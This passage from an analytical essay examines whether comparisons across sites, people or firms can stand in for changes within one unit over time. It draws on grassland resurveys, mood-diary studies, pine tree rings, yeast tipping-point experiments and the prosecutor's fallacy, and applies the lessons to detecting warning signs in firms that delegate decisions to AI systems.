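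Missing plots can bias the result, and more visits would not fix this. Haring, Midolo and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE Resurvey of Central European Grassland Vegetation*, selected 527 historical plots near the Austrian border with the Czech Republic and Slovakia. In 2024 they could reliably relocate and resurvey only 255 of them. The next year they added 146 other old plots from the same areas, choosing whichever they could find. If ploughed or built-over grasslands are harder to find, the remaining plots give too favourable a picture. Erdős and colleagues likewise had to leave out a plot that had become a tree plantation.

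A second survey of firms would have similar problems, although firms are easier to find again than unmarked meadows. A different manager might answer the questions, and firms that had gone bankrupt or given up on AI would not answer, even though their experience would matter most for a warning.

### What made the sites diverge

Many of the sites that left the expected path had started from different conditions. On the dunes, cottonwoods could grow in a damp hollow but not on a dry ridge. Johnson and Miyanishi report that the last crop mattered in the New Jersey fields because it determined the watering, fertilizer and herbicide the land had received. If records of the starting conditions exist, a researcher can deal with such differences by comparing only sites that began alike.

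The species growing nearby also mattered. In central Tennessee, the first trees on old fields were elms and hackberries, not pines, because no pines are native there. At Glacier Bay, the relevant measure was a site's distance from spruce when the ice left. A map of today's forest would give the wrong distance, because spruce has spread since. The equivalent for a firm might be whether its suppliers and competitors already used AI when it began, and whether it could hire people who had done the work before. A survey would miss this if it covered only present conditions.

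The effects of calendar dates are harder to deal with. Two fields in North Carolina both yielded sweet potatoes in late autumn, but the next year ragweed dominated one and horseweed the other. The available seeds depended on the time of year when farming stopped and on which plants grew nearby. The weather in the year of abandonment also affected the New Jersey fields. On a much larger scale, the grasslands that Haring and colleagues studied lay in similar landscapes until Czechoslovakia collectivized its farms in the mid-twentieth century. Large uniform fields then replaced small ones on the Czechoslovak side of the border, while Austria kept far more of its old field pattern.

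Conditions can even reverse. Midolo and colleagues estimate that plant richness in Europe generally fell from 1960 to 1980 and rose from 2000 to 2020, possibly because pollution eased and warmth-loving species spread. A forecast based on sites that developed during the decline would have been wrong during the recovery, however well the researcher had matched the sites' soils and neighbours. Similarly, firms that began using AI in 2022 learned on much weaker systems than firms that begin now.

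## Whether differences between units match changes within one unit

The typing example used invented numbers to show a relation across people that was the reverse of the relation within each person. To find out how often real data show such a reversal, researchers need many units and many measurements of each one. Psychologists have such data from people who report their moods several times a day, and tree rings provide a yearly record of each tree's growth.

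### Six groups of people, measured many times

Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, reanalysed six earlier studies from the United States and the Netherlands. In five of them, people rated their moods or symptoms one to ten times a day for 6 to 100 days. The sixth was a sleep study that recorded heart rate and how much it varied with breathing.

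They arranged each data set as a table with a column for each person and a row for each occasion. A column gives the correlation between two variables in one person over time, and a row gives the correlation across people on one occasion. To keep the comparison fair, they tried to use equal numbers of columns and rows. The first sample had 78 people with about 130 reports each, so they drew 78 reports at random from each person and built 78 cross-sections. They used unequal numbers only in the largest sample, where they compared 535 people with 85 cross-sections of 58 people.

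The table shows the average correlations. The numbers in brackets are standard deviations, taken over people for the within-person correlations and over occasions for the others.

| Pair of variables | Sample | Within one person | Across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood and loss of pleasure | 1 | 0.47 (0.23) | 0.75 (0.07) |
| Depressed mood and worry | 1 | 0.40 (0.22) | 0.71 (0.08) |
| Fear and avoidance | 1 | 0.23 (0.23) | 0.46 (0.11) |
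| Heart rate and its variation with breathing | 2 | −0.35 (0.22) | −0.39 (0.08) |
| Positive and negative mood | 3 | 0.05 (0.23) | 0.01 (0.09) |
| Positive and negative mood | 4 | −0.33 (0.28) | −0.26 (0.07) |
| Positive and negative mood | 5 | −0.58 (0.21) | −0.50 (0.09) |
| Positive and negative mood, calm forms | 6 | −0.46 (0.21) | −0.66 (0.07) |
| Positive and negative mood, excited forms | 6 | −0.39 (0.22) | −0.43 (0.08) |

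Fisher and colleagues count four of the nine pairs as agreeing, all of them measures of positive and negative mood. Heart rate also appeared to agree until they removed the influence of each person's earlier readings, which lowered its within-person average to −0.18. No average changed sign, so none of the nine pairs resembled typing speed and errors.

The symptoms in the first sample were 1.6 to 2 times as strongly correlated across people as within one person over time, probably because people who are often depressed also tend to worry a lot. A cross-section reflects these lasting differences between people as well as how the two feelings rise and fall together over time.

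The averages of single variables matched much better, for 14 of the 15 compared. But this is weak evidence of ergodicity, because in a complete table the average of the row averages always equals the average of the column averages. The two can differ only if the calculations use different observations, for instance because some reports are missing.

### What the group result says about one person

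The correlation between low mood and worry across people averaged 0.71, with a standard deviation of 0.08. A therapist who applied this to individuals might expect almost every patient's correlation over time to fall between 0.55 and 0.87. But the correlations within people averaged 0.40 and ranged from −0.11 to 0.89. If they were roughly normally distributed, fewer than a quarter were in the expected range.

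Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one variable that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for. That share is about 50% for the group correlation but only 16% for the average within-person correlation. For some patients it is close to zero, so worry is almost no help in predicting when they will feel low.

Fisher and colleagues are particularly concerned about fear and avoidance. The standard treatment for phobias exposes patients to what they fear, on the assumption that less avoidance will lead to less fear. Yet the two were only weakly related within the average person. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* points out that a small portion of people even had a negative correlation, so they appeared more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid. (This doesn't show that exposure fails for them, since a correlation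 between reports made four times a day is not the effect of a treatment.)

Even when the averages agree, they can be a poor guide to one person. In the third sample, the two averages were almost identical, at 0.05 and 0.01, so positive and negative mood had essentially no relation on average. But most people in the sample did show a relation. The two moods clearly rose together in some people and clearly moved in opposite directions in others.

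### How much of the spread is sampling error

In the paper's best-known result, the standard deviation was two to four times larger within individuals than within groups. The result is stated as a difference in variance, but the ratios of variances would be about 4 to 16.

A more serious problem is that the two standard deviations measure different things. One describes how much people differ from each other. The other describes how much a group's correlation changes from one occasion to the next, and much of that is sampling error. When a correlation r comes from n independent observations, its standard error is roughly

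(1 − r²)/√n

For the 83 people in the third sample, with r close to zero, the sampling error is 1/√83, or 0.11. The observed spread across occasions was 0.09, so sampling error could explain all of it. The same is true of six of the nine pairs. With ten times as many people in each cross-section, the sampling error would shrink and the ratio would probably rise, even if no individual had changed.

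Sampling error also inflates the spread across people, but by much less. Each person in the third sample gave about 94 daily reports, so error alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.10. The observed figure was 0.23, and subtracting the error leaves

√(0.23² − 0.10²) ≈ 0.21

This assumes that each day's report is independent of the previous day's. When Fisher and colleagues removed the dependence between reports, the observed spread fell only from 0.23 to 0.21, so most of the difference between people seems to be real.

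The comparison of single variables has the same problem, but worse. For depressed mood, on a scale from 0 to 100, the paper gives a standard deviation of 22.01 within individuals and 2.77 across them. But 43 of the 78 people had an anxiety or depressive disorder and the rest were healthy, so they can hardly have differed by only 2.77 points. That figure is close to 22.01/√78 = 2.5, which is how much we would expect an average of 78 such people to vary. In the third sample, the ratios of the within-individual to the across-individual standard deviation were 9.25 and 9.14, close to √83 = 9.11. These ratios seem to show little more than that averages vary less than individuals do.

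Fisher and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism by acknowledging that small samples may reduce the agreement between group and individual results. They suggest that larger samples and fuller models could help separate non-ergodicity from other unexplained variation. Adolf and Fried object that ergodicity is not necessary, but they dispute only how to interpret the measurements, not the measurements themselves. Neuroskeptic remarks in the magazine column *Psychology, Neuroscience* that the paper's basic point is not new.

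Other work also suggests that the differences between people are more than noise. *Psychology Is a Property of Persons, Not Averages or Distributions* identifies published group-level claims that describe only a minority of the participants, and reports four experiments that ruled out several explanations based on noisy methods. *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* gives the example of the stress hormone cortisol, which is higher on average in people with mood disorders. But when researchers followed 30 individuals, the relation between cortisol and mood differed greatly between them.

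An analyst who is roughly right about the average firm could therefore still be badly wrong about a particular one. Fisher and colleagues recommend that researchers who collect cross-sectional data also measure a subsample repeatedly. In a survey of 400 firms, this might mean measuring the same 50 every month, which would show both the average relation within a firm and how much that relation differs between firms.

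### Brain scans of 4,423 children

Sign reversals occur in real data. In *Nonergodicity and Simpson’s paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* (2026), Mistry, Branigan and colleagues analysed brain scans of 4,423 children aged 9 or 10. Each child completed 360 trials of a task that measures self-control. In most trials, the child pressed a button as quickly as possible to show which way an arrow pointed. In 60 trials, a stop signal meant the child should not press.

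The team first compared children, asking whether those with slower average reactions had more activity in a given part of the brain. Then they compared trials within each child, asking whether activity rose or fell when the child reacted more slowly than usual, and averaged the results across children.

The two comparisons gave opposite results for the default mode network, a set of regions involved in daydreaming. Slower children had more activity there, but each child tended to have less on slower trials. The results also reversed for the time children needed to cancel a response. Children who stopped quickly had more activity in many regions, including some that support self-control, but within a child, several of the same networks were more active on trials when stopping took longer. Mistry and colleagues suggest that the brain may work harder when a child is struggling to stop.

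Nobody can observe stopping time on a single trial, so the team inferred it with a computational model. The reaction time result doesn't depend on that model, so it is more secure than the stopping time result. The team also compared the two levels in four ways on each of four measures of behaviour, and the levels diverged in all 16 combinations.

Some of the divergence could still come from using different measures of brain activity. The comparison between children used the difference in activity between successful stops and correct button presses, while the analysis within each child used changes in activity from trial to trial. This explanation is less likely because the divergence remained when three alternative measures were used for the comparison between children.

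The associations are also weak. The maps of differences between children include correlations as small as 0.05, which account for 0.25% of the variation. A correlation that small is detectable in a sample of over 4,000, but it is almost useless for predicting how one child's brain will behave.

Following individuals over time does not solve the problem if researchers then average across them. Of the children, 1,936 expected a stop signal more the longer they went without one, while the other 2,487 expected it less. In half of the brain networks, the relation between stopping time and activity had opposite signs in these two groups, so the average within-child relation in those networks was wrong for at least one group. Similarly, a trend averaged over firms might be wrong for both cautious and careless adopters.

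Neuroscience News' *The Myth of the Average Brain* says the findings may help in designing support for children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. But the study tested no treatment, and all its trials took place in one visit. A child whose self-control improves over several years might come to resemble the children who already stop quickly, even if the relation from trial to trial within a child is the reverse of the relation between children.

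### Faster growth in warm places, slower growth in warm years

Uncommon Ground applied Fisher's result to plants, noting that most known links between leaf traits come from comparing species averages. Its author argues that ecologists need to measure individual plants to find out how such links arise within them. Tree rings record the growth of individual trees over enough years to test a forecast.

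Perret, Evans and Sax (2023), in *A species’ response to spatial climatic variation does not predict its response to climate change*, studied ponderosa pine, a tree that grows across much of western North America. They collected cores at 23 sites, which gave them yearly growth records for 339 trees. They measured growth as the area of new wood in a cross-section of the trunk, because a ring of a given width contains more wood in a thicker tree.

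Average temperatures in the region were fairly stable until about 1982 and then rose. The team fitted a model to growth between 1900 and 1982 and used it to predict growth between 1982 and 2015. Leaving out rainfall, the separate seasons and the size of each tree, the model was in outline

growth = k + b·(site's average temperature) + w·(year's difference from that average)

It is a form of the between-within regression that economists use, with b for the relation across places and w for the relation across years. (The full model works with the logarithm of growth.)

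The estimate of b was positive and that of w was negative, so trees grew faster at warmer sites but more slowly in warmer years. The forecast based on places therefore showed growth rising after 1982, while the forecast based on years showed it falling. Growth fell, and the forecast based on years matched it much better. The forecast based on places was less accurate at sites that had warmed more (the correlation between warming and accuracy was −0.42). Above about 0.5°C of warming, it tended to predict the opposite of what happened.

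The gap widens in projections to 2100. Under very high emissions, the relation across places implies that growth could increase by as much as 300%, whereas the relation across years implies a decline at most sites. Trees at most sites will probably grow more slowly, so a forester who relied on the relation across places would overestimate future growth.

Only 23 sites determine b, and they differ in soil and much else besides climate. If that made the estimate poor, the method also failed, because anyone forecasting from differences between sites would have had to use the same estimate. However, a 33-year test favours the relation across years, because slow changes in the forest have little time to show up.

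The choice of trees probably does not explain the result either. Many tree-ring researchers deliberately pick trees that are sensitive to climate. *Sampling bias overestimates climate change impacts on forest growth* found that growth in such samples of ponderosa pine varied 14% more on average than in nearby forest inventories. Perret and colleagues sampled every suitable tree in a fixed plot, except at 10 sites where the terrain or undergrowth prevented it.

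Rainfall affected growth differently from temperature. Trees grew faster at wetter sites and, to a lesser extent, in wetter years, so a forecast based on differences between sites would have overestimated the effect but got its direction right. Space-for-time substitution can therefore be usable for one variable and misleading for another, even with the same trees at the same sites.

Evans and colleagues list opposite responses to temperature across space and time in other trees, grassland productivity, herbaceous plants and birds. They also cite tree species that grow more slowly in warm years throughout their range, even at its cold edge, where ecologists expected warming to help.

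### Fast responses and slow ones

The relation between sites and the relation within single trees can both be true of the pines because comparisons between places include the effects of slow adjustment, which short records don't capture. In *Scientists might be using a flawed strategy*, a University of Arizona news release about the study, Evans points out that one tree's rings record how a single set of genes copes with cooler and warmer years, whereas the trees at each site have evolved to suit its average conditions. Evans says the climate is changing too fast for evolution or migration to save the trees.

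An invented formula shows how much the timing matters. Suppose a site warms by one degree and stays there. The immediate effect on growth is w, and slow adjustment gradually moves the effect towards b, so that after t years it is

w + (b − w)·(1 − e^(−t/τ))

Here τ is the time it takes for about 63% of the slow adjustment to happen. Let w be −5% and b be +10%. If τ is 200 years, growth is still about 3% below its old level after 30 years and takes about 81 years to return to it. If τ is 2 years, growth returns to that level in less than 10 months. The relation across places is the same in both cases, and it gives the wrong sign for the change until growth is back to its old level.

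The formula assumes that the site survives the interim, that b describes where it will end up, and that the fast response stays constant. Perret and colleagues warn that trees may suffer more as conditions move beyond what they are adapted to, in which case even the forecast based on year-to-year variation would be too optimistic.

Sometimes the relation across places reflects a second cause as well as a delay. In *Space cannot substitute for time*, van den Brink, Canessa and colleagues studied how fast dead plant material decays. More rain sped up decay in all of their experiments, but along a climate gradient, decay was slower in wetter places. They attribute this to climate's effect on the quality of the plant material.

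How well the gradient across sites predicts change within one site may depend on the forecast's time horizon. If a site became wetter, its existing plant litter would decay faster. If plants with slower-decaying litter later took over, the long-run result might be closer to the gradient. Forecasts for five years and for five hundred could therefore reasonably use different estimates of how moisture affects decay.

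### Tundra plants: the right direction, the wrong size

In the tundra, comparisons across places did better. Elmendorf, Henry and colleagues (2014), in *Experiment, monitoring, and gradient methods used to infer climate change effects*, compared three ways of estimating how plant communities respond to warmer summers: comparing places, tracking changes over time, and warming plots experimentally with small open-topped chambers. Repeated surveys of 85 plant communities in 28 regions of North America and Europe supplied the data for the first two.

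Their measure was the community temperature index, which is the average temperature value of the species in a plot, weighted by how much ground each covers. A species' value is based on how warm the summers are in the places where people have recorded it. If a species at 8°C covers 60% of the vegetation and one at 12°C covers 40%, the index is 9.6°C. If each later covers half, the index rises to 10°C.

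The index was higher in warmer regions, in warmer periods and in plots that researchers had warmed. The changes over time and the effects of the experiments were nearly identical in size, but the effect per degree was significantly larger across regions. Elmendorf and colleagues conclude that comparing places can indicate the direction of change over a few decades, but not its size.

The researchers suspect that slow responses explain why warming had a smaller effect in the experiments than across regions. The experiments give some support for this, because the effect increased the longer an experiment lasted. If it kept increasing at the same rate, several decades of warming could produce an effect as large as the one across regions. The researchers caution that this extends a straight line beyond their data, and that the effect can't increase forever.

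The agreement in direction is also a little easier to achieve than it looks, because the index uses temperatures from the places where each species grows and is therefore almost certain to be higher in warm regions. Its construction did not guarantee that it would also rise in warm periods, so that part of the result is informative. However, the result does not show that comparing places would work as well for a measure without this built-in link to geography.

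Averaging over many species may also have helped, since their individual peculiarities partly cancel out. But even for a summary measure, differences between places may not match changes over time. Elmendorf and colleagues note that grasslands in wetter places have more species, while rainy years generally do not have the same effect.

### What goes with agreement

Fast adjustment has the clearest support. Evans and colleagues expect comparisons across places to be more reliable for insects and microorganisms, which have short generations, than for trees, and more reliable for mobile organisms than for immobile ones. The Everglades killifish and the seasonal timing of European plants, where substitution worked, fit this expectation. Ponderosa pine, which can live for centuries, is at the other extreme. Tundra vegetation is in between, since it had begun to change in the expected direction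 but by less than the comparison across regions implied.

Differences between units also seem more likely to match changes within one unit when one cause dominates. Water limits growth at dry sites and in dry years alike, which may be why rainfall had the same sign in both comparisons of the pines. Perret and colleagues found that the relation between temperature and growth across places depended on how much rain the sites received, so growth at a warm, wet site is poor evidence of how a dry site will respond to warming. In the first sample of people, lasting differences between them probably acted as a second cause, which made their symptoms look more closely linked than they were within a typical person.

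There is also some support for the earlier argument that comparisons across places work better over a long horizon. They did fairly well over the 21,000 years of the pollen record and less well over a few decades in the tundra. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two studies measured different things in different vegetation. Forecasts from yearly variation also become less reliable over a long horizon, because they leave out slow responses.

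Nobody yet knows how long firms take to make slow adjustments such as building safeguards. If they take two years, a survey of firms might be a reasonable guide to where those firms will be in ten years but a bad guide to where they will be next year. A warning about next year would then have to come mainly from changes within firms, even if the survey covered many more firms.

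## Whether warning statistics keep their meaning across units

The checks on fields, people and trees mostly compared averages or slopes. A warning based on critical slowing down needs a variance or an autocorrelation, which are harder to carry over from many units to one. In the formula y = f(s) + u, where u is what is peculiar to each unit, the average across units is correct if u averages zero at every stage. But the variance across units also includes the spread of u, which does not shrink as the sample grows.

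### Lasting differences look like slow recovery

Give each firm a baseline m, the gap it normally has between what its AI system does and what its managers want. Write z for its distance from that baseline in a given quarter:

x(t) = m + z(t)

z(t+1) = a·z(t) + noise

Within one firm, m never changes, so the variance over time is W = σ²/(1−a²), as before. Across firms on a single day, m varies as well. If a firm's baseline is unrelated to how far it happens to be from that baseline, the two variances add up, as they did in the exercise example:

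variance across firms = B + W

Here B is the variance of the baselines. Stable firms with a = 0.5 and σ² = 1 have W = 1.33. If B = 3.93 (a standard deviation of about 2), the variance across firms is 5.26. Firms with identical baselines, the same σ² and a = 0.9 also have a variance of 5.26. An analyst cannot tell from this figure whether the firms close a tenth of each gap per quarter, or close half of it and have different baselines.

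Comparing early and late firms solves the problem only if B is the same at both stages. Suppose a rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If B is 3.93 at both stages, the variance rises from 5.26 to 9.19. The difference is still correct, but the variance less than doubles, whereas within a firm it almost quadruples. If only the early firms have different baselines, the variance is 5.26 at both stages and the warning disappears. If a stays at 0.5 but the late firms are more varied, the survey gives a false alarm. This last case seems quite likely for AI, since firms that delegate most of their decisions may be delegating very different kinds of decision.

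### Autocorrelation needs a second date

A single survey has one reading per firm, so there is no next value to correlate it with. With two surveys a quarter apart, the analyst can correlate the firms' first readings with their second ones. Both readings contain m, which adds B to their covariance. The distances from baseline add a·W, because their own lag-one autocorrelation is a. Dividing by the total variance gives

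correlation across firms = (B + a·W) / (B + W)

For the stable firms, this correlation is (3.93 + 0.67)/5.26, or 0.87, although a is 0.5 in every firm. Firms near a tipping point with identical baselines would give 0.90. With 100 firms, the standard error is about 0.02, so the analyst could not reliably tell the two cases apart. If σ² = 0.79 and B = 4.21 instead, firms with a = 0.5 have a variance of 5.26 and a correlation of 0.90, and no sample is large enough to distinguish them from the firms near a tipping point.

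In one firm's record, variance can rise only because shocks have become larger, and checking autocorrelation helps avoid mistaking this for a warning sign. This check is much weaker across firms, because differences in their baselines raise both variance and autocorrelation.

Waiting longer between the surveys helps. If they are k quarters apart, a^k replaces a in the formula:

| Time between surveys | Stable firms (a = 0.5), different baselines | Firms near a tipping point (a = 0.9), same baseline |
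|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 2 quarters | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 1 year | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 2 years | 0.75 | 0.43 |

A difference in baseline is permanent, while even a slow recovery eventually finishes. Two surveys taken two years apart would therefore easily distinguish the explanations, provided that the baselines did not change, but surveys half a year apart would not distinguish them at all.

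The same is true of subtracting each firm's earlier reading to remove its baseline. The variance of the change over k quarters is 2W(1−a^k). For one quarter it is 2σ²/(1+a), which falls from 1.33 for the stable firms (a = 0.5) to 1.05 for those near a tipping point (a = 0.9). This reverses the sign of the warning, because a firm that recovers slowly also changes little from one quarter to the next. Over eight quarters, the variance is 2.7 for the stable firms and 6.0 for those near a tipping point. The earlier reading can therefore serve as a baseline only if the time between readings is long compared with the recovery time.

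### Yeast that differed only in stress

Researchers can make B very small in a laboratory, as Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012) did in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* with populations of budding yeast living on sucrose. Yeast cells break sucrose down outside the cell, so each cell feeds partly on sugar that its neighbours released. Dense populations do well, and very sparse ones can die out.

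Every day the team moved a small fraction of each population into fresh medium. At a dilution factor of 750, for example, they transferred 1 part in 750. Dilution acts like a death rate, so a higher factor means more stress. At a factor of 250, populations always survived. From 500 to 1,600, they either settled at a stable density or went extinct, depending on their starting density. Above 1,600, they always collapsed. A later reanalysis, *Systematic analysis and optimization of early warning signals for critical transitions*, also puts the tipping point at 1,600.

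To test the warning signals, the team kept each group of populations at one fixed dilution factor, let the densities settle, and then followed at least 46 replicates per group for five days. Because no population moved towards the tipping point during the test, the comparison between groups was a space-for-time substitution, with each dilution factor representing a stage in the approach to the tipping point.

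As the theory predicts, the standard deviation of density more than doubled nearer the tipping point, and the autocorrelation time (how long a fluctuation lasts) rose from under two days to over a week. If fluctuations die away exponentially, the day-to-day a rose from less than 0.61 to more than 0.87. The standard deviation began to grow substantially at a dilution factor of about 1,000, well before the collapse.

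One population could not have shown this in five days, because it gives only four pairs of consecutive days and a standard error of about 0.25 when a is 0.87. Forty-six independent populations give 184 pairs, which reduces the standard error to about 0.04. A survey of several hundred firms seemed to offer the same benefit.

The yeast populations had the same biology and food, and the researchers decided how much stress each one got, so no factor like good engineers could have made the stressed populations different from the start. Dai and colleagues also estimated how long populations took to return to their stable density, and this return time increased too. This is a valuable check because lasting differences between replicates could inflate the autocorrelation but would not slow any population's return. In a separate test, they added salt for one day. Populations at low dilution factors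 recovered, while those at higher ones went extinct.

Later experiments filled this gap by following the same kind of yeast over time as conditions slowly deteriorated. Variation and autocorrelation again rose before the collapse, but how well these signals worked depended on which condition was deteriorating.

Even in this favourable case, the choice of statistic mattered. The coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, rose more than fourfold, partly because populations were sparser under higher dilution, which lowered the mean. Skewness, a measure of lopsidedness that other researchers had proposed as a warning signal, showed no systematic change.

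The populations also collapsed by the same mechanism, but the units in a mixed group may not. In *Early warning signals*, Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) collect cases in which the usual signals are absent or reversed. In one model, predators feed on a fast-growing prey population whose numbers fluctuate chaotically. As predation approaches the level that wipes out the prey, the variance of prey numbers falls, although their autocorrelation rises. Boettiger and colleagues warn that a positive sign in one system can be a negative sign in another. If a survey mixed firms whose variance rises before collapse with firms whose variance falls, the two changes could cancel out in the overall figure.

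A company could come close to the yeast design by drawing lots among hundreds of similar branches, as in the earlier example with departments, letting the branches adjust, and then measuring each one several times.

### One week of moods and the onset of depression

The best-known attempt to use such comparisons on people is *Critical slowing down as early warning for the onset and termination of depression* (van de Leemput, Wichers and colleagues, 2014), which used data from 535 people in the general population and 93 patients with depression. The participants rated how cheerful, content, sad and anxious they felt up to ten times a day for five or six days. The researchers related the fluctuations in these ratings to how each person's depression changed afterwards. In both groups, the ratings of people who were about to shift into or out of depression tended to have higher autocorrelation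 and variance.

This design avoids the problem with baselines because it computes the statistics from each person's own series, so a cheerful person and a gloomy one can have the same a. But people can also differ permanently in a. Suppose one person always has a = 0.6, while another goes from 0.3 to 0.5 in the months before a depressive episode. Based on a week of ratings, the first would seem closer to a transition, even though only the second is slowing down.

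Helmich, Schreuder and colleagues (2024) make this criticism of all the early studies that compared people in this way. In *Slow down and be critical before using early warning signals in psychopathology*, they argue that one snapshot of each person's emotional dynamics "cannot reveal critical slowing down". To test for it, researchers have to follow the same person and see whether the statistics rise before a transition. Some of the early studies found that higher autocorrelation and variance predicted worse mental health months or even 2.5 years later, but others did not.

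The first study to track warning statistics within a person described a single case. Later studies were larger and usually followed people who were likely to change, such as patients coming off antidepressants. The table uses figures Helmich and colleagues compiled from four studies that looked for rising autocorrelation in moving windows. The ranges reflect different analysis settings or emotions.

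| Participants | Reports | Transitions preceded by a signal | False alarms among people without a transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 122 young adults at risk | Once a day for 183 days | 24–30% | 24–30% |
| 20 adults with bipolar disorder | 5 a day for 122 days | 25–36% | 16–25% |
| 43 adults in remission from depression | 5 a day for 122 days | 37–42% | 6–22% |
| 41 adults with depression | 5 a day for 122 days | 44% | 27% |

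In the young adults, the signal was about as common without a transition as before one, so it provided essentially no information. It did better in the other groups but still missed most transitions. In the last study, the signal appeared in 4 of the 9 people who had a transition and in about 9 of the 32 who did not. Roughly 4 of 13 alarms (31%) were therefore correct, compared with 22% if there had been an alarm for everybody.

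These within-person results do not prove that slowing down never precedes depression, because the samples are small and the failures have several possible explanations. Helmich and colleagues point out that some episodes follow a severe shock, such as a bereavement, and would give no warning of this kind. Emotions may also recover faster than a few reports a day can capture. Dablander, Pichler and colleagues (2022), in *Anticipating critical transitions in psychological systems using early warning signals*, found that the signals are very sensitive to noise and that whether they occur at all depends strongly on the specifics of the system.

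They do weaken the original interpretation of the differences between people. If people with high autocorrelation were further along a common path to a tipping point, each person's autocorrelation should rise fairly consistently as they move along that path. A lasting difference in a could still be useful. Someone who always recovers slowly spends longer in a bad state after each setback, and may be easier to push into depression. Similarly, a survey that measured recovery in each firm could identify firms that are slow to correct their AI systems, but it would not show that those firms are getting slower or that other firms will become like them.

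### Two humps in the tree cover

Some researchers use the whole distribution in a snapshot, not just its variance, to argue that a tipping point exists. The standard example is tropical forest and savanna. Satellite images show that, where rainfall is intermediate, many places have dense tree cover and many have sparse cover, but relatively few are in between, so a histogram of tree cover has two humps.

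The most widely accepted explanation involves fire. Grass burns easily, and regular fires kill young trees, which keeps a savanna open. A closed forest canopy shades out the grass, so fires do not spread and the forest stays closed. The same rainfall can therefore support either state. On this reading, the humps mark the two stable states, and the dip between them lies near the threshold that separates patches that would become savanna from those that would become forest.

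Paige, Patterson and Hastings (2026) explain in *Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems* why ergodicity cannot justify this inference. Each stable state has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points that lead to it. A patch that starts in the forest basin stays there and never visits the savanna states, just as each person in the earlier example kept one of two kinds of coin forever.

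Paige and colleagues propose a weaker requirement than ergodicity. The observed patches must be spread over several basins, and each must have had enough time to approach the stable state of its own basin. The patches should also share the same general environment. Ergodicity is then unnecessary, because the researcher wants to know which states exist, not how much time one patch spends in each.

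This requirement covers less than an early warning needs. Suppose that large disturbances occasionally push patches across the threshold. Let p be the yearly chance that a forest patch becomes savanna, q the chance of the reverse, and F the share of patches with forest. The shares stay constant when as many patches leave forest as enter it:

F·p = (1 − F)·q, so F = q / (p + q)

A forest share of 60% is equally consistent with p = 2% and q = 3%, where a forest patch lasts 50 years on average, and with p = 0.02% and q = 0.03%, where it lasts 5,000 years. The sizes of the humps therefore don't show how likely a forest is to tip.

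Whether the two states exist is also disputed. Critics argue that differences in the environment, rather than two stable states in the same environment, may produce the pattern. If half the patches had soil that suits only forest and half had soil that suits only savanna, the histogram would still have two humps, but no patch would have a tipping point. However, Paige and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that researchers may underestimate how common two stable states are if they ignore vegetation's effect on climate.

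Researchers could settle this by starting identical patches with different tree cover and recording the cover each one reaches. Dai and colleagues ran an equivalent experiment with yeast. At the same dilution factor, populations that started above a critical density survived and those that started below it went extinct, so differences in the environment could not explain the outcome. Such experiments are mostly infeasible for whole landscapes.

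Patches may also not have reached equilibrium. Paige and colleagues note that what looks like a stable state may be a long-lived transient, a temporary state that lasts longer than anyone has observed it. Their example is coral reefs. Some ecologists think coral and seaweed are alternative stable states, but reefs change slowly and storms or other disturbances keep interrupting them, so they are unlikely to be at equilibrium.

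Firms are probably even further from having settled. If firms deliberate for years and then reorganize within months, a survey could find many that delegate under 20% of their decisions, many that delegate over 80% and few in between, even without a tipping point near 50%. The low-delegation group would then consist of firms that have not reorganized yet, and they could still turn back halfway once they started.

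### Choosing units because they collapsed

*Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) shows that choosing units because they have already failed, then looking for warning signals in their records, produces false alarms. The same problem would affect an analyst who tried to avoid the difficulties above by studying firms where delegation to AI has already gone badly wrong.

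The name comes from a mistake in court. In a case that reached the California Supreme Court in 1968, an expert witness put the chance that a random person would match the culprit's description below 1 in 12 million. The lower courts convicted a man who matched. But the chance that an innocent person matches is different from the chance that a person who matches is innocent. In a city of millions, several people might fit the description. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction.

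Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a threshold. They kept every parameter constant, so there was no approaching tipping point for an early-warning signal to detect. Even so, 266 of 1,000 runs collapsed by chance. For each of these runs, they took the stretch of data ending just before the collapse, computed variance and autocorrelation in moving windows, and measured whether these statistics tended to rise.

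The collapsed runs showed rising trends more often than the full set of runs, although all runs followed the same rules. A population can cross the threshold by chance only if it declines several times in quick succession. These declines leave several unusually low readings in a row at the end of the record, which raises the variance and autocorrelation of the last windows.

Boettiger and Hastings do not count these as successful warnings, even though the populations did collapse, because at the moment of the forecast the population is still under a strong pull back towards its normal state and will most likely recover. The signal reflects the excursion itself, not a weakening of the pull. When they instead fitted a model of a system approaching a threshold, none of the 266 runs gave a false sign of approach, though they caution that this method could still give one.

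The error could badly mislead someone concerned about AI. Suppose that 50 of 5,000 firms lose control of an important AI system, and that 30 of those 50 had a rising variance beforehand. Someone who studied only the 50 failures would find that the signal preceded 60% of them. But if 20% of the other 4,950 firms also had a rising variance, there would be 990 false alarms, and only 30 of the 1,020 alarms, or about 3%, would have been followed by a failure. The 60% might also overestimate how often slowing down occurs before a failure, because some of the 30 may have been stable firms that had a run of bad luck.

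False alarms can be common even without selection. Evers, Borsboom and colleagues (2024), in *Early warning signals of complex critical transitions in deterministic dynamics*, simulated four competing species whose numbers can oscillate or fluctuate chaotically. Warning statistics fluctuated even in runs with constant parameters and no random noise. Evers and colleagues therefore judged each statistic by its false alarms as well as the transitions it detected, and found no universal signature of an approaching transition.

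Replicated experiments avoid the selection problem because researchers keep every replicate, whether or not it collapses. An analyst of firms could similarly choose the firms before anyone knows which will fail and count the alarms in all of them. The study needs enough failures to be informative, so the analyst has to follow more firms when failures are rarer.

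## Countries at different stages of AI delegation

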